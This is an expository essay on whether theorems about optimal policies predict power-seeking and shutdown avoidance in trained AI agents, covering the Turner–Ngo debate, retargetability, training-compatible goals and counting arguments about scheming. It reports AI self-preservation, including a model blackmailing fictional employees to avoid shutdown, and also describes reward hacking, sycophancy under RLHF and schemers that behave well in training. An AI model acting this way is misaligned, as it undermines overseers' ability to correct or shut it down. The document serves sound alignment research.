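One counterexample disproves a claim about all agents, and anyone can check one in an environment with five states. The optimal agent in the shutdown example avoids OFF because A gives more reward, even though it has no drive to survive. This refutes the claim that an AI system would avoid shutdown only if someone had given it such a drive. The example is unrealistic, but that doesn't matter because the claim was supposed to hold in general.

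The same example shows that a fixed reward for being off is not enough to make the agent leave the shutdown decision to people. If OFF gives a reward of $r$ per step, going there is worth $9r$, while going to A is worth 16.2. The optimal agent therefore never shuts itself down if $r$ is below 1.8 and does so immediately if $r$ is above 1.8, whatever anyone wants. It is indifferent only when $r$ is exactly 1.8. A fixed reward might still work if combined with other mechanisms.

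Turner and colleagues use this method to test ideas from their own field. They give an environment in which the option with less POWER is more often optimal, which refutes the idea that optimal policies seek POWER by definition. They also test empowerment, an older measure of control based on how much an agent's actions can influence what it observes $n$ steps later. In one tiny environment, a state's empowerment depends on whether $n$ is even or odd, so it doesn't converge as $n$ grows. They also compare two states that have the same empowerment for every $n$, although only one lets the agent choose an intermediate result and a final result independently.

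Theorists still work this way, for example in the 2025 signalling-game version of the off-switch problem.

Turner described the general method in Ngo's thread. Nobody can predict exactly what a superintelligent agent would do, but we can rule out a policy by finding a better one, since the agent would presumably find it too. Turner compared this to playing the chess champion Garry Kasparov. You may have no idea how he will open, but you can be confident that he won't allow checkmate in two moves. This argument goes further than a counterexample because it assumes that the real agent is good enough to notice the better policy.

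### Ngo's objection and Turner's concession

The exchange began with the claim that "most" goals lead agents to seek things like power. Ngo replied that this depends on how the agent develops. He thought a highly intelligent planner with no goals yet would probably develop such tendencies if trained on a random reward function, but a randomly initialised neural network would probably get stuck early and never form the concept of a goal. When Turner explained that the claim was mostly about optimal policies, Ngo answered that "thinking about optimal policies at all is misguided".

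Ngo's example was the optimal policy for humans, meaning the best arrangement of neurons for reproductive fitness. People with such brains would probably be born knowing arbitrarily large amounts of information. Knowing this doesn't help anyone predict or change what actual people do.

Turner disagreed, citing the convergence proofs and the need for a strong story about schemes that are unsafe at the optimum. Turner also argued that optimal behaviour is easier to theorise about than near-optimal behaviour, so it is the natural place to start. Ngo also objected to focusing on near-optimality, because the optimal policy in anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and require infinite computation. Ngo added that one can understand a system without knowing the optimum. For example, Ngo knew almost nothing about optimal play in the video game StarCraft, but could still say that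 AlphaStar, a program that plays it, wasn't going to take over the world.

Turner compared the theory to a physicist's spherical cow, a crude model that one improves by accounting for its important differences from reality. Ngo replied that this cow had infinite weight, so although the model seemed to predict that the cow would roll downhill, it actually predicted that the cow would swallow the hill.

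Turner's best reply was to distinguish optimal behaviour that a real agent could find from optimal behaviour that it couldn't. Suppose the laws of physics granted godlike powers to anyone who performed some convoluted series of actions. Performing it would be optimal for almost any goal, but no real agent would find it. By contrast, people can easily see that avoiding shutdown helps with most goals, so a reasonably intelligent agent could see it too. This is a sensible test for which results might carry over to real agents, though it relies on a judgement about what is easy to find, which the theorem doesn't provide. It also assumes that the agent pursues the reward function it was trained on, and Ngo doubted that as well.

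Turner later added a note to the thread saying that Ngo had been "very right" and that failing to listen was "a serious error" that had made Turner's work much less impactful. The concession weakens the case for using optimal policies to predict what training produces, but it doesn't affect the counterexamples, which don't assume that real agents are optimal.

Turner's note also said that the power-seeking theorems may still apply to a goal that a system has learned and uses internally to compare plans. Such a system could favour keeping its options open even if its behaviour were far from optimal for the reward function used to train it. The convergence theorems don't show whether training produces such systems.

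## The case that optimal policies say little about trained models

Turner had cited convergence proofs in the exchange with Ngo but later rejected them as a guide to real agents. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued that the proofs don't apply "even a little—even in spirit", and that policy gradients will probably not produce an agent whose main aim is to get reward. The essay covers methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly and don't plan with a model of the environment.

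### What reward does in an update

In the policy gradient estimate, reward affects the update only through the advantage $\hat A_t$. This number determines how far the parameters move for each sampled action and whether that action becomes more or less likely. In a 2024 memo, Turner described reward as roughly a learning rate for each sampled action, but noted that PPO uses the advantage instead.

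The policy network doesn't normally receive the reward as an input. PPO usually trains a second network to predict returns, but the policy doesn't use those predictions to pick actions. So nothing in the update requires the policy to represent reward, let alone pursue it. The update makes some actions more likely in some situations, whatever internal process produces them.

Suppose training on the shutdown example has produced a policy that goes from START to HUB and then to A, and we then swap the rewards of A and B. The optimal policy now goes to B, but the trained policy will keep going to A until further training changes its parameters. The proof of the power-seeking theorem relies on the best route changing when the rewards are swapped, whereas a trained policy depends on the rewards only through the episodes sampled during training.

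### A better outcome that training misses

Suppose instead that the policy goes to HUB in only one episode in a thousand, and always picks A when it gets there. With the earlier rewards and $\gamma = 0.9$, an episode returns 9 if it goes to OFF and 16.2 if it goes to A. The engineer collects a batch of 100 episodes. The chance that none of them visits HUB is

$$0.999^{100} \approx 0.905$$

So in about nine batches out of ten, every episode returns 9. If the engineer measures each advantage against the batch's average return, all the advantages in these batches are zero and the policy doesn't change, whether the reward in A is 2 or 2 million.

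In most of the other batches, exactly one episode visits HUB. The average return is then 9.07, that episode has an advantage of about 7.1, and the update pushes the policy strongly towards HUB. A longer run will therefore probably find the better route. Batches without a visit leave the policy unchanged, so the chance of missing HUB in 100 batches (10,000 episodes) is less than one in 20,000. But if the policy went to HUB only once in a million episodes, a run of 10,000 episodes would miss it 99% of the time. The argument is therefore strong when a policy almost never tries a behaviour, but weak if the behaviour turns up every few hundred episodes.

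Turner illustrated the same point with cocaine on the other side of the world. Value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation, carries a high reward back to every state from which the agent can reach it. If the cocaine gave enough reward, the resulting policy would travel there to get it. Turner argued that real agents don't explore like that, because an agent that tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself.

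Oliver Sourbut, commenting on *Reward is not the optimization target*, agreed that this kind of training can't reinforce an action the policy has never tried, unless an update for another situation carries over through the network's shared parameters. Sourbut also pointed out that reinforcement learning algorithms exist in large part to ensure enough exploration.

In the same discussion, Turner called the focus on optimal policies "a red herring", left over from the days when researchers used tables on toy problems and could find the optimum in reasonable time. In the 2024 memo, Turner wrote of having "misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems" because of the idea that reinforcement learning creates reward maximisers.

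### What a trained policy pursues

A policy can collect a lot of reward without aiming at it. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Suppose a person trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a reward button each time it succeeds. Training strengthens whatever led to the success, such as recognising rubbish and grabbing it. Even if the robot later learns that the button causes this strengthening, Turner sees no reason why it would seize the button, since training never strengthened an interest in it.

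Turner argues that selecting agents for getting reward need not favour agents that seek reward, since evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet people mostly want other things. Selection for reward also selects for whatever goes along with it. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours agents that seek reward, the goal or red objects.

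Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, disagreed in a comment on *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to do better by choosing the actions it expects to bring reward than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should come to favour the first approach. Lukas Finnveden added that a model in RLHF can almost always do slightly better by working out which action will get the highest reward from the human. If raters prefer a pleasing wrong answer to the correct one on two prompts in a hundred, a model that aims for approval will get rewards on those prompts that a model aiming for correctness will miss. Training has to sample the pleasing answers before it can reinforce them, but it probably will, because flattery and false confidence are not extremely rare in language models.

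Another commenter wrote a story, which Turner approved, about how an agent might resist this pressure. The agent learns early on to be honest. It later sees that if it successfully tricked a human, training would make it more inclined to trick people, so it avoids doing so. Daniel Filan doubted the story because training in a complicated environment also rewards trying new things, which would lead the agent towards some form of manipulation.

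Turner's essay left open what happens when engineers start from a pretrained language model, as they do in RLHF. In a note added in 2025, Turner conceded that such a model can have thoughts about reward from the start, and that RLHF may well reinforce them. This is a substantial concession because the robot example depends on the robot having no such thoughts when training begins. Turner still considers the question empirical.

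Part of the dispute is about words. Ngo suggested distinguishing the target of the training algorithm, which is reward, from the target of the resulting policy. Evan Hubinger and Chris van Merwijk said that their paper *Risks from Learned Optimization* had drawn this distinction three years earlier. For the power-seeking theorem, the policy's own target often makes no difference. A policy that acts optimally in all five states of the shutdown example avoids OFF whatever its own target is. The target matters in situations that training didn't cover, where a theorem about the training reward doesn't predict what the policy will do.

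### Researchers and planners

Researchers choose algorithms to get higher reward, even though a single update isn't aimed at it. An engineer whose agent is stuck at a return of 9, and who hears that another team has reached 16.2, will add exploration until the agent finds A. But this works only if someone knows that a higher score is possible, and researchers also care about computing costs and about methods that work on many tasks. Choosing algorithms this way also doesn't settle what the resulting network pursues.

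Agents that plan are a bigger exception. Jacob Cannell objected to Turner that an agent that could predict the effects of its own future updates could also predict future reward, and would pursue it. In the shutdown example, an agent with an accurate model of the dynamics and rewards can work out that HUB is the better choice without having visited it, so the missed samples don't matter.

Turner accepts that an agent optimises reward if it chooses actions mostly by searching for ones that score well on an explicit reward function. The standard example is AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that picks the actions that maximise its expected reward. People still disagree about AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It searches through possible moves and uses a neural network to evaluate the positions it reaches. Turner argues that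 it optimises the network's evaluations, which may differ from the reward. Critics reply that with enough search the program reaches actual wins and losses, so the network's errors stop mattering.

Who is right depends on how far the agent searches. Suppose a network values HUB at 8 instead of the correct 18, but correctly values OFF at 10 and A at 20. An agent that looks one step ahead from START goes to OFF, while one that looks two steps ahead sees A and goes to HUB. So theorems about optimal policies are more informative about agents that search deeply with a good model than about policies that come straight from PPO.

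### Thorstad on shuffled rewards

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) doesn't dispute the mathematics of the power-seeking theorem. His objections would apply even if training always found the optimal policy.

One of them concerns the meaning of power. An agent has more POWER when it is better placed to achieve its goals, so it could seek POWER to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea. An argument that AI systems threaten humanity must show that they would pursue power far enough to disempower people permanently. Thorstad compares power to money, which would help him achieve many of his goals, though he wouldn't rob a bank to get it. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might close off some of an AI's options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

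Thorstad's most inventive objection replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move between freely but never leave. Suppose that, in the shutdown example, Dreamland has 98 states and the agent can stay in any of them for as long as it likes. Suppose also that we assign a different reward to each of these states and to A and B. An agent that maximises average reward settles in the state with the highest reward, which is in Dreamland for 98% of the possible assignments. When OFF was a single state, the agent chose it in only one case out of three. In Thorstad's own version, every room is one step from the start, so Dreamland is favoured at every discount factor.

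The states in Dreamland can be harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep. Thorstad argues that this puts defenders of the theorem in a dilemma:

- If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland and stay there, the threat is easy to remove, because engineers can teach their agents about Dreamland.
- If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are all much alike and value them similarly, they give up the kind of counting that made shutdown look unlikely in the first place.

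The numbers support the second point. If all 98 dream states must have the same reward, Dreamland is best in only one case out of three, just as OFF was. This assumption about which rewards can differ lowers the predicted share of agents that choose Dreamland from 98% to 33%.

The best response is probably to accept the second option and defend the assumption. Most goals that people would give an AI system depend more on which projects it pursues in the outside world than on how it counts sheep. This claim about likely goals is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

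Thorstad supports this point with an example about his own values. He assigns 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping these values gives a person who likes robbing old ladies and hates helping them, but Thorstad doesn't think he could easily have become that person. If he adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, there are 24 ways to assign the four values, and 18 of them put the highest value on a crime. Yet listing more crimes doesn't make Thorstad more likely to commit one. He argues that an agent's values come from learning, and that even imperfect learning can make some assignments far more likely than others. In his memo, Turner also objects to inferring what training will produce by counting possibilities.

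This objection defeats the assumption that all members of an orbit are about equally likely, but it doesn't show that training makes the safe ones likely. To support that claim, Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons, but a model's answer in a chat is weak evidence of what it would do as an agent.

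### Amodei on predictions from first principles

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, criticises an informal version of the power-seeking argument. In that version, developers train a model on many different tasks, most of which are easier with more power. The model therefore learns a general tendency to seek power, which it then applies to the real world. Amodei thinks that people who treat this as proof of doom rely on "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" with many hidden assumptions. He adds that people who don't build AI systems every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how easily a clean-sounding story can turn out to be wrong.

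The charge of hidden assumptions fits the step from Turner and colleagues' theorem to a claim about trained models, but not the theorem itself, which lists its assumptions. Amodei singles out the assumption that a model must have one narrow goal and pursue it by whatever means work best. He says Anthropic's research suggests instead that models pick up a wide range of humanlike characters, or "personas", from the text they learn from, and that later training mostly selects among these. Training can also teach a model how to do a task, so that it doesn't have to work out the means from the goal alone. A model that has learned to stop when asked might go to OFF even though a return of 16.2 is available elsewhere.

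One of his examples would have been hard to predict from rewards alone. Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, apparently concluded that it must be a "bad person", and began to behave destructively in other ways. Researchers solved the problem by telling Claude that it should cheat whenever it could because this would help them understand the environments. A theorist could have predicted the cheating, since it earned reward, but it is much harder to see how a theorem about optimal policies would have predicted the wider bad behaviour, or that changing the instructions would stop it.

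Another experiment is closer to the theorem's subject. When researchers told Claude they were going to shut it down, it sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who controlled the shutdown button. Amodei reports that models from other major developers often did the same. These results make GPT-4o's good answer about cancer research less reassuring. They also match the prediction that agents tend to avoid shutdown, but they don't show why the models did so. The models may have reasoned that they could not finish their tasks after a shutdown, or imitated the rebellious AIs of science fiction, which Amodei lists as a possible source of dangerous behaviour.

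Amodei takes the risk seriously. He expects complicated training to produce many strange behaviours, some persistent and destructive, and thinks power-seeking could arise as a personality trait, without any means-end reasoning. But he rejects the claim that first principles show dangerous behaviour to be inevitable, or even probable.

Some readers of the essay objected that the usefulness of power is a fact about the world, seen in markets, biology and computer security. They argued that current models show little power-seeking because they are still weak, and that a developer who builds a strong system without it will lose out to one who builds a stronger system with it. Others replied that a model can understand an incentive without acting on it. A coding agent might recognise that taking over the world would slightly raise its chances of finishing a program, and still just write the program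 because training shaped it to do that.

These readers disagree about how much of a capable system's behaviour will come from planning towards a goal rather than from trained habits. Amodei says that models become more coherent over long periods as they take on longer tasks. If that coherence comes from planning, future models will resemble the agents in the theorems more than today's models do.

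## The case for proving theorems about training instead

Engineers may never reach an optimal policy, but one can try to prove theorems about the training processes they run. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) took this approach in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They noticed that the swap in the original power-seeking proof works for any agent whose choice changes in the right way when the rewards change, even if the agent doesn't always pick the best outcome.

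### Retargetability

Their theorem covers any decision procedure that takes a parameter $\theta$, such as a reward function, and brings about each possible outcome with some probability. A planner is one example, and a full training run together with the policy it produces is another. Let $D$ and $L$ be two sets of outcomes, such as dying and staying alive, and let $p(D \mid \theta)$ be the probability of an outcome in $D$. The procedure is retargetable from $D$ to $L$ if a single shuffle $\phi$ turns every parameter that favours $D$ into one that favours $L$:

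$$p(D \mid \theta) > p(L \mid \theta) \;\Longrightarrow\; p(D \mid \phi\theta) < p(L \mid \phi\theta)$$

The procedure is $n$-fold retargetable if, in each orbit, $n$ different shuffles do this, the procedure accepts all the shuffled parameters, and no two shuffles ever produce the same one. The theorem is that in every orbit,

$$\#\{\theta \text{ favouring } L\} \;\ge\; n \times \#\{\theta \text{ favouring } D\}$$

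The proof is short. If $k$ members of the orbit favour $D$, each of the $n$ shuffles turns them into $k$ different members that favour $L$. These $n$ groups don't overlap, so at least $nk$ members favour $L$.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with a Pac-Man who can die to a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple. The numbers 10, 5 and 0 say how much he values each outcome, and there are six ways to assign them:

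| Assignment | Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 10 | 5 | 0 | ghost |
| first, ghost and cherry swapped | 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| first, ghost and apple swapped | 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |
| second | 10 | 0 | 5 | ghost |
| second, ghost and cherry swapped | 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| second, ghost and apple swapped | 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |

Two assignments favour death. Applying two swaps separately to each one gives four different assignments that favour survival. So $n = 2$, and assignments favour survival by four to two, the same margin as for avoiding OFF in the shutdown example.

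Pac-Man no longer has to maximise anything. If he picks the worst outcome, he dies only in the two rows where the ghost has value 0. If he picks each outcome with probability proportional to $e^{u/5}$, where $u$ is its value, he dies 67% of the time when the ghost has 10, 24% when it has 5 and 9% when it has 0, so death is more likely than survival only in the two rows where the ghost has 10. If he ignores the values and picks one of the three outcomes at random, he dies one time in three in every row.

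A procedure that always chooses the ghost is not retargetable, because shuffling the values never changes its choice. Turner and Tadepalli call it "stubborn". A model that had learned to stop whenever asked, whatever its other rewards, would be a less contrived example.

The factor $n$ also makes the result stronger than the original theorem, which guaranteed only that at least half of the cases that favour either option favour the larger one. The guaranteed share is now $n/(n+1)$, or three-quarters when $n = 3$. Suppose HUB in the shutdown example also led to a third activity, C. For an agent that maximises average reward, any assignment of rewards that makes OFF best could then be rearranged to make A, B or C best. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways, and 18 of these make the agent avoid OFF.

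### Whether training is retargetable

To apply the theorem to a training process, one has to ask whether, if an engineer shuffled the rewards and trained again from the start, the behaviour would shift to match the new rewards.

In the shutdown example, the answer depends on how long training lasts. Suppose the initial policy chooses evenly at START and HUB, and rewards of 0, 1 and 2 are assigned to OFF, A and B in all six possible ways. With $\gamma = 0.9$, OFF is worth 10 times its reward under this policy, and going to HUB is worth 4.5 times the sum of the rewards in A and B. OFF is therefore worth more when its reward is 2 and also when its reward is 1, because 10 is greater than 9. One exact gradient step makes shutdown more likely in four of the six cases, while training to convergence produces shutdown in only two. Training for one step isn't retargetable away from OFF, because no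 shuffle of the rewards can turn the four cases that favour OFF into four different cases that favour HUB when only two such cases exist.

Turner and Tadepalli apply their idea to a much larger environment, the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player explores a temple full of traps and rewards are rare. They begin with the first move, when the player has five actions, including "down". A simple learning algorithm tries actions, records their rewards and then sticks with the best. This algorithm is four-fold retargetable from "down" to the other actions, so at least four-fifths of the reward functions with a preference lead it to choose another action.

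But if the player dies unless the first move is "down", the same tendency makes the player tend to die. So retargetability over single actions is not enough for power-seeking, and the training process has to be retargetable over final outcomes.

Turner and Tadepalli treat the screen after 1,000 steps as the outcome. Far more final screens are possible for a player who has left the first room than for one who has stayed. If an agent picks the final screen with the highest reward, $n$ is the number of screens possible after leaving divided by the number possible after staying, rounded down. Because $n$ is large, most reward functions lead the agent out of the room.

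Real algorithms don't search through every screen, so the last part of the analysis considers reinforcement learning with a fixed reward for each item the player ends up holding. DQN, a 2015 algorithm that combines Q-learning with a neural network, explores too poorly to leave the first room under any such rewards, so nobody can retarget it to the other rooms. An algorithm that could explore three more rooms and find a sword would stay in the first room only if the key there were worth more than the sword, and swapping the two rewards would send it out for the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, a later algorithm that handles the game well, to be even more retargetable.

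This argument infers what the algorithms would do from earlier findings about how well they explore, rather than from training them on shuffled rewards and counting how often they leave the room. Turner and Tadepalli speculate more broadly that more impressive algorithms tend to be more retargetable. This is plausible because people want training methods that work for many tasks. It would also explain why weak agents don't resist shutdown, since they can't learn the necessary behaviour at all. But an engineer could test the claim directly in a small environment, and the theorem doesn't make that test unnecessary.

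### Goals that fit the training data

Retargetability compares training runs that use different rewards. But an engineer usually has one reward function and wants to know what the resulting model will do in a situation that training didn't cover. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) took up this question in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*.

"Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents" assumes that the agent learns a goal during training and that a reward function can represent this goal, though it may differ from the reward function used for training. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the agent's actions in the training states are optimal. This set can include goals the designers did not intend. In training on the video game CoinRun, the coin is always at the end of the level, so a goal of reaching the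 coin and a goal of reaching the end both fit the training data. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new state, where one action shuts it down and the others lead elsewhere. The agent can't return to any state it visited in training. Rewards are never negative, and $\gamma$ is close to 1.

The shutdown example can play this role if the agent has never seen any of its five states before. The only change is that OFF now gives its reward once, on arrival, while A and B give theirs for as long as the agent stays. At $\gamma = 0.9$, going to OFF returns 0.9 times its reward, and going to A returns 8.1 times A's reward. If the agent still prefers OFF, OFF's reward must be at least nine times A's. If we swap the two rewards, the agent can collect the larger one repeatedly in A, so it now avoids OFF.

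The swap involves only states that training never reached, so the new goal fits the training data as well as the old one. This step connects the theorem to training. The same swap works with B, so $n = 2$, and at least two-thirds of the training-compatible goals with a preference lead the agent to avoid shutdown. In general, $n$ is the number of states that the agent can reach and keep returning to, provided that $\gamma$ is high enough for each. The true share can be larger than the guaranteed share. For example, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the agent avoids OFF in all six arrangements, because a reward of 1 in A gives a return of 8.1, while a reward of 2 in OFF gives only 1.8.

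Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the training-compatible set, which lets them turn a share of goals into a probability. They list this among their simplifying assumptions and ask for work on how likely it is to hold. They also keep a form of optimality: their agent pursues its learned goal optimally, even in states it has never seen, though it may generalise badly as judged by the training reward.

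### Turner's objection to the random draw

Turner, whose theorem Krakovna and Kramar had built on, objected in an online discussion that the random draw was already known to be a bad approximation of trained networks. The evidence was a network that had learned to steer a mouse through mazes. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. Countless goals fit that training perfectly, such as "reach the bottom-left square in any new maze", and most of them involve neither cheese nor the top-right corner. Yet in new mazes the network tended to head for the top right and looked for cheese more strongly once it got there. Turner had predicted roughly this from what training had reinforced, while a random draw would have made it extremely unlikely.

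Krakovna agreed that the assumption was strong and might not hold, and that the training-compatible set doesn't predict in general how a network will behave in new situations. Krakovna also said that the result was about standard reinforcement learning and not intended for language models. But Krakovna argued that power-seeking is a special case. If most goals favour it, we can predict it without knowing which goal the network has learned, and power would probably be useful to a network drawn to cheese and corners too. Another participant added that the network needn't contain anything that looks like a reward function, as long as its behaviour is optimal for one.

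Turner accepted that the assumptions would predict power-seeking if they were true, but denied that they made it probable. One can nearly always find a reward function that fits behaviour after the fact, but this doesn't help predict the behaviour.

Krakovna's defence works only if the features learned in training have nothing to do with shutdown. But a network may have learned something that applies directly to the new choice, such as stopping when people ask. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) also applies his objection about shuffled values to this defence. He argues that current models learn general features of situations, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never come across one. Under the random draw, what it had learned about garden snakes would make no difference.

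Thorstad grants that training may include too few shutdown requests, and CoinRun shows that an agent can learn general features without learning the right one. But CoinRun is also evidence against the assumption that training picks a goal at random from those that fit the data. Moving the coin in only a couple of percent of training episodes was enough to make the agent seek it, even though a vast number of strange goals still fitted the enlarged training data.

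### Counting functions or counting parameters

The same dispute arises over a more general kind of argument, that training will probably produce something bad because bad possibilities outnumber good ones. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attacked a version about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training to pursue other aims later. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had written that a great many goals could motivate a schemer, while a model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

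Belrose and Pope replied that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. There are $10{,}000^2$, or 100 million, pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions from inputs to sums is

$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000} \approx 1.10 \times 10^{430{,}100{,}828}$$

The training data contained 992 problems, and about $2.75 \times 10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions fit them perfectly. A function picked at random from these has a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting each new problem right. Only about 1 in $10^{185{,}000{,}000}$ of the functions gets more than half of the new problems right. Networks trained on this addition task do generalise, which nobody would ever see if training picked at random.

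Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. When the researchers rewarded a network for failing on data outside the training set, it fitted the training data almost perfectly and did no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training passed close to such networks but ended at one with 98.5% accuracy on new data, so something about training avoids the bad solutions.

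Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no known reason to favour one. The resulting probabilities depend on how one lists the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord (a straight line joining two points on a circle) is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random within the circle. The problem does not specify which method to use. The shutdown example has the same flaw, since the majority against OFF disappears when rewards attach to whole histories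 instead of states.

Defenders of counting arguments, including Evan Hubinger, answered that one should count parameter settings rather than functions. For example, suppose a toy network has four parameters, each 0 or 1, and gives a strange answer to some new question only if all four are 1. It can compute two functions, one normal and one strange, so counting functions makes them equally likely. But 15 of the 16 parameter settings produce the normal one. In real networks, simple functions tend to have more parameter settings than complicated ones, which would explain why a network learns to add instead of memorising 992 sums.

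This answer removes the absurd prediction, so the addition example doesn't refute every counting argument. In reply to the evidence from mazes and CoinRun, Hubinger's side can say that a sufficiently capable schemer would give the right answers in training whatever its goal. Good performance in training then wouldn't narrow down the schemer's goal the way it does for a simple game-playing network.

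But counting parameter settings is much harder than counting functions. Nobody knows how to measure what share of a large network's settings would produce a schemer, and Hubinger acknowledged that researchers don't understand the parameter space well enough to make such arguments effectively. One commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* argued that of all the settings of a huge network that produce a superintelligence, only a tiny fraction would be friendly. The reply was that very few of the possible DNA sequences for an animal as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily, so what matters is the selection process.

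The change also undermines the guarantee in Krakovna and Kramar's theorem. Swapping the rewards of two unseen states turns one training-compatible goal into another, but nothing ensures that the two goals have equally many parameter settings. Suppose a goal that favours shutdown has $w$ times as many settings as each of the $n$ goals that the swaps produce from it. If training picks settings at random, the chance of avoiding shutdown within this group is

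$$\frac{n}{n+w}$$

With $n = 2$, this chance is 2/3 if $w = 1$, about 2% if $w = 100$, and 99.5% if $w = 1/100$. The theorem doesn't determine $w$, so someone who wants to apply the theorem to a real network would have to estimate $w$ from experiments.

Belrose and Pope go too far in the other direction when they put the probability of scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less, since a bad argument for scheming isn't evidence that scheming is rare. They offer some further reasons, such as networks' tendency to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, but these are brief and far from conclusive.

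### Work from 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers revisit these questions but don't prove a new theorem about training. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the retargetability theorem, like the original one, doesn't describe any particular agent. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines three strengths of instrumental convergence, the idea that some means are useful for many ends. It finds that in many situations no suitable notion of power ranks an agent's options, so the idea yields no prediction. The idea is more likely to yield one when an agent has a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

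*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a route to shutdown avoidance that doesn't depend on counting goals. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for shutting down. At $\gamma = 0.9$, being one step away from shutdown is worth 9. If the agent mistakes this value for a reward and can wait where it is, it expects to collect 9 at every step, for a discounted total of 90. It therefore puts off shutdown forever, even though it was trained with a reward for shutting down. This kind of mistake comes from how an agent learns, so studying only the optimal policy for the true reward would miss it.

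Other researchers have tried to train agents that don't favour staying on. Thorstad describes a 2026 experiment by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins in small grids where pressing a button made the episode longer. The reward scheme encouraged the agents to choose short and long episodes equally often and to collect as many coins as they could in either, and they learned to do both almost perfectly. Moving more coins into the long episode wouldn't lead such an agent to choose it more often, so its choice of length isn't retargetable in the way that worries Turner and Tadepalli. But the agent also often passes up the extra coins, and Thorstad notes that this loss can be arbitrarily large.

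Tests on language models don't yet show whether training gives models goals that lead them to avoid shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (2026) presents a way to test whether an agent complies with a shutdown request added to its task. The goals in these tests come from the instructions, whereas Krakovna and Kramar's result concerns goals acquired in training. *ShutdownMod* proposes running the same tests on models deliberately trained to have bad goals. This would show how such goals affect compliance, but not how often ordinary training produces them.

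## How close trained policies come to optimal ones

The three views in the preceding sections rest on different guesses about the gap between trained and optimal policies. If the gap is usually small, theorems about optimal policies are a fair guide to trained models. Measuring the gap requires the trained policy's return and the highest possible return, but for most tasks nobody knows the highest possible return.

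### Games with known optima

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, computed that number for 155 common benchmark environments: 67 Atari games, 55 levels of computer-generated games and 33 small grid worlds. Their program visited every state and recorded what each action did there, producing a complete table for each environment, in some cases with tens of millions of states. They called the collection BRIDGE.

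PPO, trained for 5 million steps on each environment, found an optimal policy in 95 of the 155 environments. DQN found one in 117, and neither algorithm found one in 36. So trained policies are often exactly optimal in small games, but assuming that PPO had found an optimal policy would have been wrong in more than a third of these environments.

Whether PPO succeeds depends heavily on a surprising property. Take the policy that picks every action with equal probability. For each action in each state, compute the average return if the agent takes that action now and acts at random afterwards. Then always pick the action with the highest number. This looks far too short-sighted to work, yet it is optimal in 104 of the 155 environments:

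| | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice on random-policy values is optimal | 80 | 24 |
| Greedy choice is not optimal | 15 | 36 |

PPO succeeded in 77% of the environments with the property and 29% of those without it. A likely reason is that an untrained policy acts almost at random, so its first updates favour the actions that appear best when followed by random play. If those actions are also optimal, even the first updates move the policy toward an optimal one.

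The shutdown example lacks the property, so the first policy gradient updates there favour shutdown. With the original rewards, going to HUB and then acting at random is worth 8.1, less than the 9 for going to OFF. Comparing pairs of actions instead shows that HUB followed by A is worth 16.2. The power-seeking theorem is about the value of having options, which random play understates because a random agent uses them poorly. But random play can reveal the disadvantage of shutdown when it forfeits rewards that almost any later behaviour would collect, as dying early does in many games.

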